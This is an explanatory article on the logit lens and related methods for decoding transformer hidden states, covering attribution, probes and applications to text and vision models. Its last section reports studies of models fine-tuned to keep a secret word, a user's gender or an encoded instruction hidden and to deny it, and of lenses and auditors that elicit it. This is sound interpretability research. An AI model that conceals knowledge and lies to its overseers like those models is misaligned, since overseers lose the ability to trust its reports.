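# The logit lens: locating token information inside a language model, and why a change of basis makes its readings noisy

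## How a transformer stores information and turns it into a prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. Nearly all large language models today are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer revises that list. The logit lens decodes these numbers partway up the stack, using the matrix that the model normally applies only after the last layer. This gives a provisional list of likely next tokens at every layer, which researchers use to work out where in the model a piece of information is located. The decoding assumes that the middle layers arrange their information along the same directions as the last layer, which holds better in some models than in others.

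### From text to the residual stream

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the prompt "Thanks for all the", which a reader of Douglas Adams would likely continue with "fish". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A token often includes the space before the word. Each token has an index (the textbook gives these four the made-up indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224) that selects one row from the embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's starting vector. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text; others handle position inside the attention layers.

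The number d is the model's width. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), it ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

From this point on, every token position has its own vector of d numbers, which travels up through the layers. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream. Its value at layer ℓ is the hidden state, written h_ℓ, and h_0 is the embedding. A layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result back:

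h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

F_ℓ consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Each of the attention layer's several heads compares the current position with itself and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of linearly transformed states at those positions. F_ℓ therefore also depends on the states at earlier positions, though the short notation omits them. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions; the feed-forward network treats each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this output is a sum of fixed vectors,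 one per neuron, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

Applying the update over and over gives the final state of an L-layer model as a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. What an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that do this by writing out the negative of what they read in. They describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and layers exchange information by adding vectors to it that later layers read. Attention heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions each, so two heads can add to the same stream without interfering with each other. Elhage and colleagues also found that in wide models, the token embeddings and the matrix that produces the final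 scores mostly use a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. This leaves most of the space free for layers to pass each other information that has little direct effect on the next token's score.

Some recent models use several parallel residual streams instead of one. *mHC* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such design, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts. Each stream has width d, and learned matrices combine the streams into one input for each layer, distribute the layer's output back across them, and mix them with each other from layer to layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques rely on a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models. A single stream is still the usual design, and researchers devised the logit lens for it.

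### The grid of layers and positions

One run of the model produces a hidden state for every layer and every token position. These form a grid, with the tokens of the prompt along the bottom and the layers stacked above them. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The four-token prompt therefore gives a grid of 4 columns and 33 rows, counting the embeddings, and each of the 132 cells holds 4,096 numbers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a grid of this kind with one decoded token in each cell, which is the usual way to display a lens's output.

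Attention runs only backward, so each column contains information only about its own token and earlier ones. The column above "Thanks" contains no information about "for all the", and its top cell gives a prediction of what follows "Thanks". Only the last column has access to the whole prompt, and the model uses the prediction from its top cell to generate text.

Jurafsky and Martin describe the stream in a column's early layers as representing the current token, and in its highest layers as usually representing the next one, since the model is trained to predict it. In the example, the last column starts as the embedding of "the" and ends as a vector that favors "fish". The logit lens is an attempt to see how the vector changes in between.

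### From the last state to a probability

After the last layer the model normalizes the state, multiplies it by a matrix, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

Two kinds of normalization are common. LayerNorm, introduced in *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016), subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias to each coordinate. RMSNorm, proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019), skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, so the two rescalings are the same when the mean is zero. Both scale the vector to length √d before applying the learned gain. The prediction therefore depends on the state's direction and not its length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing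 by zero. Most current transformers also normalize the input to every attention and feed-forward layer, a design known as pre-norm. The stream itself stays unnormalized, so the model needs one more normalization after the last layer.

Writing N for this last normalization, the read-out is

z = W_U N(h_L)

W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. (Some authors write it transposed, with one column per token.) The vector z holds one score per token, called a logit. Belrose and colleagues give vocabulary sizes from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 to over 250,000 for BLOOM, both openly available models. Many models reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding, but the name is still slightly misleading because the unembedding does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which a token's embedding goes straight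 to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, so "Barack" gives "Obama" a high score, whereas an inverse would give back "Barack".

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, since the factor cancels. Only the gaps between logits matter.

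### Dot products and a toy vocabulary

Each logit is the dot product of the state and the token's row of W_U, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The logit is large and positive when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. We call the row the token's read-out direction because the logit depends on how closely the state aligns with it. A token with a longer row gets a more extreme logit at the same angle.

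We can illustrate all of this with a model that has two dimensions and four tokens. Its read-out directions point right for Paris, up for Rome, left for London and down for Berlin. Suppose the final state is (3, 1), an arrow that goes three units right and one unit up.

| Token | Read-out direction | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.865 | 1 |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.117 | 2 |
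| Berlin | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.016 | 3 |
| London | (−1, 0) | −3 | 0.002 | 4 |

Paris's logit is two higher than Rome's, so Paris is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Like real models, the toy model has more tokens than dimensions, so its read-out directions cannot all be independent, and any push toward Paris also pushes away from London.

The toy example omits normalization. RMSNorm without a gain would shrink (3, 1) to about (1.34, 0.45), which keeps the four tokens in the same order but lowers the probability of Paris to 0.61. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes one of the example's two dimensions. It would turn (3, 1) into (1, −1), and Paris would tie with Berlin. In a real model, subtracting the mean removes only one dimension out of thousands, so the example represents one better without LayerNorm.

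### Bases and rotations

An arrow drawn on a sheet of graph paper has coordinates (3, 1). On a transparent sheet laid over the first, with its axes turned 45 degrees counterclockwise, the same arrow has coordinates of roughly (2.83, −1.41). The arrow has not moved, and its length is √10 on either sheet. Each sheet's axes define a basis, a set of directions used to write a vector as coordinates.

The basis (or frame) of a language model's layer is the set of directions along which the layer stores information. These directions need not line up with individual coordinates. In Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, subtracting the embedding of "big" from that of "biggest" and adding the result to the embedding of "small" gives a vector whose largest dot product is with the embedding of " smallest". Something like "superlative" evidently corresponds to a direction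 in that embedding space, and that direction may involve any number of coordinates.

A rotation is a change of basis by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix. (Strictly, the definition also admits mirror images, which make no difference to anything that follows.) If Q acts on two vectors a and b together, their dot product survives:

(Qa)·(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a·b

Because the rotation Q preserves dot products, it also preserves lengths and angles. Multiplying by Qᵀ restores the original vectors exactly, so a rotation destroys no information. In the two-dimensional picture, a rotation turns every arrow on the sheet by the same angle. If only one arrow turns, its dot products with the others can change.

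The architecture doesn't dictate which basis the residual stream uses. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, without changing the model's behavior. The learned gains of the normalizations have to be folded into the neighboring matrices first. The neurons of the feed-forward network can't be rotated this way, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes the individual coordinates more likely to mean something on their own.

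### Rank, entropy and KL divergence

Researchers who decode hidden states get a full set of logits for every cell of the grid, so they need ways to summarize them. One is a token's rank, which is its place when all tokens are ordered by logit, with 1 for the highest. Softmax preserves this order, so logits and probabilities give the same ranks. Rank is easy to read in a vocabulary of 50,000, where a token may climb from place 20,000 to place 3 over a few layers while its probability stays small. But rank doesn't show how far apart the tokens' scores are, and token frequency can distort it. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post about one of the newer lenses, warns that a lens can score well on rank by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces.

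Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, at 2 bits for four tokens and about 15.6 bits for 50,000. The toy prediction has an entropy of 0.66 bits. Swapping the probabilities of London and Paris would not change this value, so low entropy shows that a prediction is concentrated but not whether it is correct.

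To compare two predictions token by token, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If p is the toy prediction and q is the prediction from the state (0, 0), which gives each city a probability of a quarter, the divergence is 1.34 bits. Swapping p and q gives 2.54 bits, because the even distribution puts a quarter of its probability on London, where the toy prediction puts almost none. Published values are therefore comparable only if they use the same order. To measure how far a lens is biased toward particular tokens, Belrose and colleagues average the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution over many positions, then compute the divergence with the model's average first.

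## The logit lens: what it computes and what a reading means

Applying the logit lens to a prompt takes five steps:

1. Run the model once on a prompt and save the hidden state h_ℓ for every layer and position.
2. Take one saved state and apply the final normalization N.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding W_U.
4. Rank the tokens by logit, or apply the softmax to get probabilities.
5. Repeat this for every cell of the grid.

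In symbols:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U N(h_ℓ)

The model's real logits are W_U N(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))). Belrose and colleagues point out that the lens amounts to setting all the remaining updates to zero. Its reading at layer ℓ is therefore the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. At the last layer no updates remain, so the reading is exactly the model's prediction.

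Suppose the four-city toy model has the state (0.5, 1) before its last layer, which then adds (2.5, 0). Without normalization, the lens ranks Rome first with a probability of 0.51 and Paris second with 0.31. The final state is again (3, 1), so the model ranks Paris first. The reading "Rome" correctly describes how the earlier state lines up with the read-out directions, but it predicts the output poorly.

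In pre-norm models, applying the logit lens is equivalent to zeroing the later layers' outputs. Older post-norm designs normalize the stream after every addition, so the later layers would change the state even if they added nothing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess network Leela, adapts the lens to this design by zeroing the later layers' outputs but keeping their normalizations.

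### Choices that change the reading

Published descriptions of the lens differ on normalization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the formula as W_U h_ℓ, without normalization. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the same normalization and output matrix that the model applies at its normal read-out. As the toy model showed, dividing by the root mean square changes the probabilities but not the ranks. The learned gain can also change the ranks, because it scales each coordinate separately. If the toy model had a gain of 3 on its first coordinate, the state (0.5, 1) would point along (1.5, 1), and Paris would overtake Rome.

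Researchers also choose where in each layer to read the state. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) read it twice per layer, just before attention and just before the feed-forward network, so they can see how each component changes the prediction. Layer numbering also varies. Some researchers use layer 0 for the embeddings and others use it for the output of the first layer, so "layer 12" can refer to two different states.

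Each reading produces some 50,000 logits, so a researcher has to choose what to report. The top token is the easiest to display, but it can miss the answer the researcher cares about. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that label news items with the letter A or B, and notes that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word. One remedy is to keep only the probabilities of A and B and rescale them to sum to one, but this can make a weak signal look strong. If A has a probability of 0.2% and B has 0.1%, the rescaled figure for A is 67%. In that study, the two measures agreed on all the large effects and differed on one small one, which the paper therefore does not rely on.

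Some authors leave out the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, covers only the last ten layers, where the decoded word fragments are legible. This is a reasonable way to avoid noise, but the analysis can't show whether the same information was present in earlier layers in a form the lens doesn't decode.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

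The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. The post examines the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.558 billion parameters, 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its main example is a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

The earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. The layers above them gave rough guesses, often of the right part of speech or register, which later layers refined. Not every column went through all of these phases. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" and then "oregressive", the correct completion. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", the model's final prediction was a comma, and the actual text continued with "billion". nostalgebraist also plotted how each layer ranked the model's final top prediction, whether or not it was correct. In most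 columns, that token had risen close to the top by the middle layers.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so applying the lens to an embedding gives nearly all the probability to the input token. But nostalgebraist found that after a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer, in KL divergence, to the final output than to the input, and that it then moved smoothly toward the output. nostalgebraist had expected a more gradual change, with the early layers still resembling the input and the late layers resembling the output.

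A commenter objected that KL divergence is not a true distance, so a large drop in divergence from the output need not mean an equally large move away from the input. An addendum to the post also measured divergence from the input. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly near the top of a vocabulary of 50,000.

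In one of the post's examples, the prompt explains what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma", then starts a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma" again, but at that position the word ranks very low until the last few layers. At the earlier position where "plasma" is the input token, the word still ranks strikingly high in the later layers. nostalgebraist guessed that the model preserves rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. The guess doesn't fit everything in the post, since the tokens "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 passage were not well preserved.

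Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, later measured the jump without using the unembedding. Using 128,000 tokens, they fitted one linear map from each layer's states back to the input embeddings and another forward to the last layer's states, then calculated how much each map rotated the states. In the Pythia and GPT-2 models they studied, with up to about a billion parameters, the first layer turned the states sharply toward next-token representations. They also found that roughly 10 million parameters, concentrated in the first feed-forward network, are enough to predict which token usually follows the current one. Early layers may therefore represent the current token mainly as a guess about its successor. nostalgebraist had considered a similar explanation but doubted it, because many early readings were odd words like "Garland" rather than plausible successors.

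A few months before the post, Kao, Wu and colleagues used nearly the same technique on BERT in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020). BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They fed every layer's states to BERT's output layer, which is a small network rather than a single matrix. In most of the models they tested, it recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers, with BERT-large as the main exception. BERT is trained to predict the word that belongs at each position, while GPT-2 is trained to predict the word after it. That would explain why the current token dominates BERT's readings and is mostly missing from GPT-2's.

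### Four claims about a reading

People can mean four different things when they report that a cell reads "Texas":

- **Decodable:** W_U N(h_ℓ) gives "Texas" a high score.
- **Present:** the state contains information about Texas, so some method could distinguish it from the state that a prompt about another place would produce.
- **Used:** later computation depends on that information, so changing it would change the result.
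- **Said:** the model will output "Texas".

A reading establishes only that the token is decodable. None of these claims implies the next.

The lens may favor a token on any prompt, so a token can be decodable without being evidence about the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by only 0.0068 bits.

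A token can also score well because it is the right kind of word. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-4B-it puzzles that required putting several objects in order, and looked for the answer in the hidden states before the model started to write out its reasoning. On the puzzles the model went on to solve, the logit lens ranked the correct object first at some cell in only 7% of cases, while the best-scoring wrong object from the same puzzle came first in 16 to 20%. Seeing one of these objects at the top is therefore no evidence that the model has solved the puzzle. On simple factual questions, the correct answer came first in 89% of cases and a plausible wrong answer in at most 5%. The readings there did contain information about the answer, but we can only tell this by comparing the correct answer with wrong ones.

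To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information. One method, activation patching, replaces a hidden state with one from another run. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) take the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and insert it at the same layer in a prompt that asks which city the Colosseum is in. The answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The lens had ranked "France" first for the inserted state and "Paris" third, so the top token was not the best guide to how the state would affect the answer.

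Zahedi and colleagues used a narrower edit on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma completes with "Austin". They removed the hidden state's component along the direction for "Texas" and added a larger component along the direction for "California". The directions came from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses an average derivative to relate a hidden state in the middle of the model to the final one. Making this edit in the column above "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". Across 40 such pairs of U.S. states, the edit produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while edits along random directions never did. The model therefore uses a U.S. state that it infers from the city but does not name in its output.

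"Texas" also becomes readable at the last word of the prompt, "is", from layer 23 of 34. Making the same edit there produced the new capital in at most 8% of the U.S. pairs, so the model does not appear to compute the capital from the information at that position. The edit can still affect the answer. On the Dallas prompt, it made the model answer "California". These results come from one small model and only from questions it answers correctly.

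The same experiments show that the model can use information before it appears in the logit lens. In questions about cities around the world, Zahedi and colleagues swapped the country at the city's position at layer 18, and the capital in the model's answer changed in 98% of pairs. The logit lens typically didn't place the country among its top five tokens at that position until layer 24. Using the logit lens to find where the country first becomes available to the model would therefore typically give a layer at least six too late.

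### Current token, next token and intermediate concept

The unembedding has only one row for "Texas". A hidden state can score highly on that row because the current token is "Texas", because the model is about to predict "Texas", or because the model has inferred Texas as an intermediate step toward a different prediction. The ranking doesn't distinguish between these cases.

All three kinds of content can appear in a single column. In Zahedi and colleagues' grid for the Dallas prompt, decoded with the J-lens, the top token above "Dallas" is "Dallas" up to layer 27. It is "Texas" at layers 28 to 30, "is" at layer 31, "Texas" again at layer 32 and a comma at the end. "Dallas" is the current token, "Texas" is the intermediate step, and "is" and the comma are candidates for the next token. The usual mixture varies between models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the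 logit lens's top token is often the current token in more than half the layers.

Researchers can separate the possibilities by choosing prompts in which each one corresponds to a different word. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 models to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese, so an English word in the readings could be neither the input nor the correct output. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability, and the entropy was about 14 bits out of a possible 15. Around the middle, the probability of the English "flower" rose sharply. The probability of the Chinese character overtook it later and rose steeply over the last five layers.

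This looks as if Llama-2 translates into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues favor the interpretation that the middle layers represent a concept that isn't tied to any language, though it lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The lens outputs only vocabulary tokens, so it would show "flower" in either case. Their further evidence comes from the positions of the states rather than the tokens they decode to.

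Tokens also don't match concepts neatly. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of a software prompt ending "reproduced the crash and filed a", where the lens scores "bug" far above "insect". Every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding, so the score alone doesn't show which sense the state contains. Other concepts have no row of their own because their names take several tokens. Lincroft and colleagues note that "Colosseum" takes four in one Llama model. A participant in their trial workshop tried a series of male and female job titles, the last of which was "pilot". Several middle-layer states ranked "steward" highly, while the final layer ranked "co" first. This was presumably the beginning of "copilot", but the ranking shows only the fragment.

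### How the lens differs from a trained probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a chosen property from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies the state by a matrix, as the lens does, but learns its matrix from labeled examples. It can therefore find information along any direction, including directions that barely change the unembedding's output.

Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them on words not in the training data. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they studied. Although the hidden states contained the count, many of the models did little better than random guessing among three answers when prompted for it.

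They then used the lens to look for where the answer went wrong, by tracking how much more probable the model's wrong answer was than the correct one. This gap widened in the last layers, and they concluded that late components suppress the correct count. The lens result is weaker support for this than it seems, because their sample contained only prompts that the model got wrong. The gap therefore had to be positive by the last layer, and if it starts near zero, it will grow even if nothing suppresses the correct count. Their patching experiments offer some separate support. When they inserted the activations of one final-layer attention head from a run that favored the correct count, Qwen2.5-3B favored that count less. But the probes in that model also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, which suggests that some of the information never reached that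 position.

Probes can also test for properties that no single token names. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image and asked only whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes on the hidden states still recovered almost every property tested with near-perfect accuracy, including how much noise the researchers had added and the colors of objects that the question didn't mention. This information was available in the hidden states, but the models may not have used it to answer.

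A probe's success partly reflects its own training. Kao and colleagues observe that the result depends heavily on the kind of probe chosen, and a flexible one may work out a property that the model itself never computes. The logit lens requires no training, so if it finds a token, the state already lines up with a direction that the model uses for its output. The state may still contain information that the lens misses, along other directions where a probe could recover it.

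A tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's final output from each layer, so it can hide what a researcher is looking for. Wendler and colleagues decided against using one because they wanted to study an English stage in the model's middle layers. Given a middle-layer state that decodes to "flower", a tuned lens would learn to return the Chinese character instead.

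## Attribution: from a reading to a location in the model

Information in a model can be attributed to a layer, a token position or a component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward network. The logit lens gives a separate reading for each layer and position. Attributing information to a component takes an extra calculation, because a hidden state is the sum of everything that earlier components added to the residual stream, and the logit lens decodes the whole sum.

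### Layers and positions

To tie a token to a layer, researchers follow its rank up a column and look for a jump. The layer where the jump appears depends heavily on how they decode the states. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it questions about U.S. states, the J-lens placed the state among its top five tokens in the column above the city's name from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens.

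Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The prompts included sums, capitals and sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The logit lens never ranked the correct token first in the first 16 layers, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network for each layer to adjust the state before the unembedding. On the sequences, these networks got more than half the answers right from layer 1, while the logit lens didn't reach 10% until layer 19. The answer probably isn't present as early as layer 1, since the network there may have learned to work out "Thursday" from a state that contained only "Wednesday". But it may well be present before layer 19, since the logit lens's accuracy jumps only when the token's representation lines up with its read-out direction.

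Attributing a reading to a single position is harder because attention copies information between positions. The same token can therefore become readable in several places, as "Texas" does above both "Dallas" and "is" in the Dallas prompt.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits a token's final logit into one contribution per component. Call the vector that a component adds to the residual stream its write. In the column that produces the prediction, let c_0 be the embedding and c_1 to c_n the writes of all the attention layers and feed-forward networks. The final state is their sum:

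h_L = c_0 + c_1 + … + c_n

Without a final normalization, the logit of token t would be the dot product of h_L with the token's read-out direction w_t. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

z_t = w_t·c_0 + w_t·c_1 + … + w_t·c_n

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in this form. An attention layer's term divides further into one term per head, and a feed-forward network's term into one per neuron.

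Real models normalize the final state, which spoils the simple sum. RMSNorm divides by σ(h), the root mean square of the state's entries, and σ of a sum is not the sum of the σs. The usual solution is to run the model, record the value σ_L = σ(h_L) and treat it as a constant. With g for the learned gain and ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the split becomes

z_t = Σ_k w_t·(g ⊙ c_k) / σ_L

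These terms add up exactly to the model's logit because σ_L is the number the model actually divided by. For LayerNorm, we also subtract each write's own mean and add a constant term for the learned bias. Subtracting the means separately is valid because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

The four-city model shows how this works. Suppose its final state (3, 1) comes from an embedding of (0.5, −0.5), an attention write of (0.5, 1.5) and a feed-forward write of (2, 0). Leaving out normalization:

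| Source | Write | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Attention | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Feed-forward | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Final state | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The feed-forward network supplies two thirds of Paris's logit. Attention contributes 0.5 to Paris but three times as much to Rome, so it moves the prediction away from Paris. Since probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, the last column is usually more informative. With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, every entry shrinks by a factor of √5, so the three contributions to Paris become 0.22, 0.22 and 0.89. The table assumes that the writes and the read-out directions use the same basis, and rotating the writes alone would change its entries.

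The calculation is exact for the direct path, where a write stays in the stream unchanged until the unembedding decodes it. It leaves out the write's effects through later layers. If an early head writes "this is about Texas" and a later network turns that into "Austin", the calculation credits the later network with the contribution to "Austin" and may credit the early head with none. The Dallas prompt is an extreme case because the unembedding decodes only the last column. Nothing written in the column above "Dallas" has its own term in the sum, even though editing the state there changes the answer.

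Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues recover part of this indirect route. They split each attention write into one piece per source position and take the dot product of each piece with the read-out direction. This shows which positions raised or lowered the logit. The state at each position mixes several input tokens, so they also estimate each token's share. If one state contributes 10 to a logit and is half "upon", and another contributes 4 and is one quarter "upon", then "upon" contributes 5 + 1 = 6.

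In one of their examples, GPT-2 Small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than that of "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". The attribution traces this gap to "report", the word that determines the verb, even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer. They compared methods on sentences where a rule of grammar identifies the deciding word, and theirs ranked that word higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words did. Allowing for mixtures helped most when the deciding word was far away. This comparison measures agreement with grammar, and a model could arrive at the right verb without relying on the word that grammar identifies. But they found that the deciding words contributed less when the model gave the wrong form the higher logit, which suggests that the attributions track something the model depends on.

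### Finding objects in an image

Vision-language models cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector and feed these vectors to a language model as if they were tokens. Each patch therefore has a column in the grid, and a researcher can apply the logit lens to that column.

In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) describe how to turn the readings into a map. They decode the state of every patch and shade the patch by the probability of a word such as "cat". Such maps had worked on LLaVA, but they found that the maps are often poor on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, where only some of the object's patches give the word a high probability. They suggest that image information spreads into the text tokens as image and text tokens mix. This is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because the image comes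 before the text and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the text can't change the patches' states. The patches may be mixing with one another, or the information may lie along directions that the unembedding doesn't decode.

To fix this, they fine-tune the model with an extra objective that raises the word's probability at patches inside the object's bounding box and lowers it elsewhere. The maps become much sharper, but this is expected because the training targets the same quantity the maps display. The improvement is therefore little evidence of where the original model stored information about the object.

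Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, use ranks instead of probabilities. They ask LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. For each patch inside the object's box, they compute the fraction of competing words, such as other colors, that the logit lens ranks below the correct one. They combine the patches' scores into one number per layer, and a simple classifier trained on the dataset's labels uses the numbers from all layers to predict whether the attribute is present. A similar classifier compares patches inside and outside the box to predict whether the object itself is present.

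Together, the classifiers separated present from absent evidence with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The layer at which the evidence became accessible varied with the model and the attribute, so no single layer would have worked for all of them. The dataset supplied the boxes, so the method checks what is at a known location but does not find the location itself.

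### Tracing toxic output to components

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for toxic text. They decoded the output of each attention head, mostly with trained lenses, and ranked the heads by how often toxic words appeared in the readings. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the top five heads accounted for about 35% of the detected toxicity. The same head ranked first across different versions of the lens and repeated training runs.

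To test whether these locations mattered, they built a toxicity direction from the unembedding and subtracted it at chosen components. They then extended the test from attention heads to six kinds of vector in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward networks. Feed-forward outputs showed the least toxicity in the readings, but editing them reduced toxic text the most. Feed-forward inputs scored high in the readings, and editing them made the text more toxic. The rank correlation between detected toxicity and the benefit of editing was −0.43. With only six kinds of vector, this correlation is too uncertain to show that the two are generally opposed, but it does not support the idea that the location with the most toxic reading is the best place to edit.

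Decoding a component's write also differs from direct logit attribution because the plain logit lens normalizes the write by its own length, which discards its size. In the toy model, the attention write (0.5, 1.5) therefore gets the same reading as a write one tenth as long in the same direction, though the shorter one contributes one tenth as much to every logit. Direct logit attribution preserves this difference because it divides both writes by the scale of the final state.

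### Finding a concealed word

Another test is to hide information in a model and check whether the lens reveals it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

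They decoded layer 32 at every position of a reply, averaged each token's probability over the positions and discarded tokens that appeared in the reply. They chose layer 32 because secret words often appeared there, a choice that relied on knowing some of the secrets. Each model answered ten prompts. For 35% of the models, the top candidate was the secret word on at least one prompt, and for 75%, the secret word was among the top five candidates on at least one prompt. On a single prompt, these rates were 16.5% and 35%.

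Asking for the word directly never worked. But a second language model that saw only the hints guessed the word at least once for 95% of the models, so the lens was not the best way to find it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later added unrelated examples to the training sets, ten times as many as the conversations about the secret. They had noticed that fine-tuning on a small set of conversations about the secret biases the hidden states toward it, which makes tools like the lens look unrealistically effective. The earlier Taboo models had trained on game conversations alone, so the success rates measured on them may be inflated.

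The follow-up added models that know the user's gender and models that obey an encoded instruction, all trained to deny doing so. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, guessed the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the lens's top tokens from a single layer. For the Taboo models, these tokens came from the markers that open the assistant's turn. On ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint, the lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Tokens from the original model before fine-tuning generally didn't help, which shows that the useful tokens came from the fine-tuned model and weren't words that the lens tends to return on any prompt.

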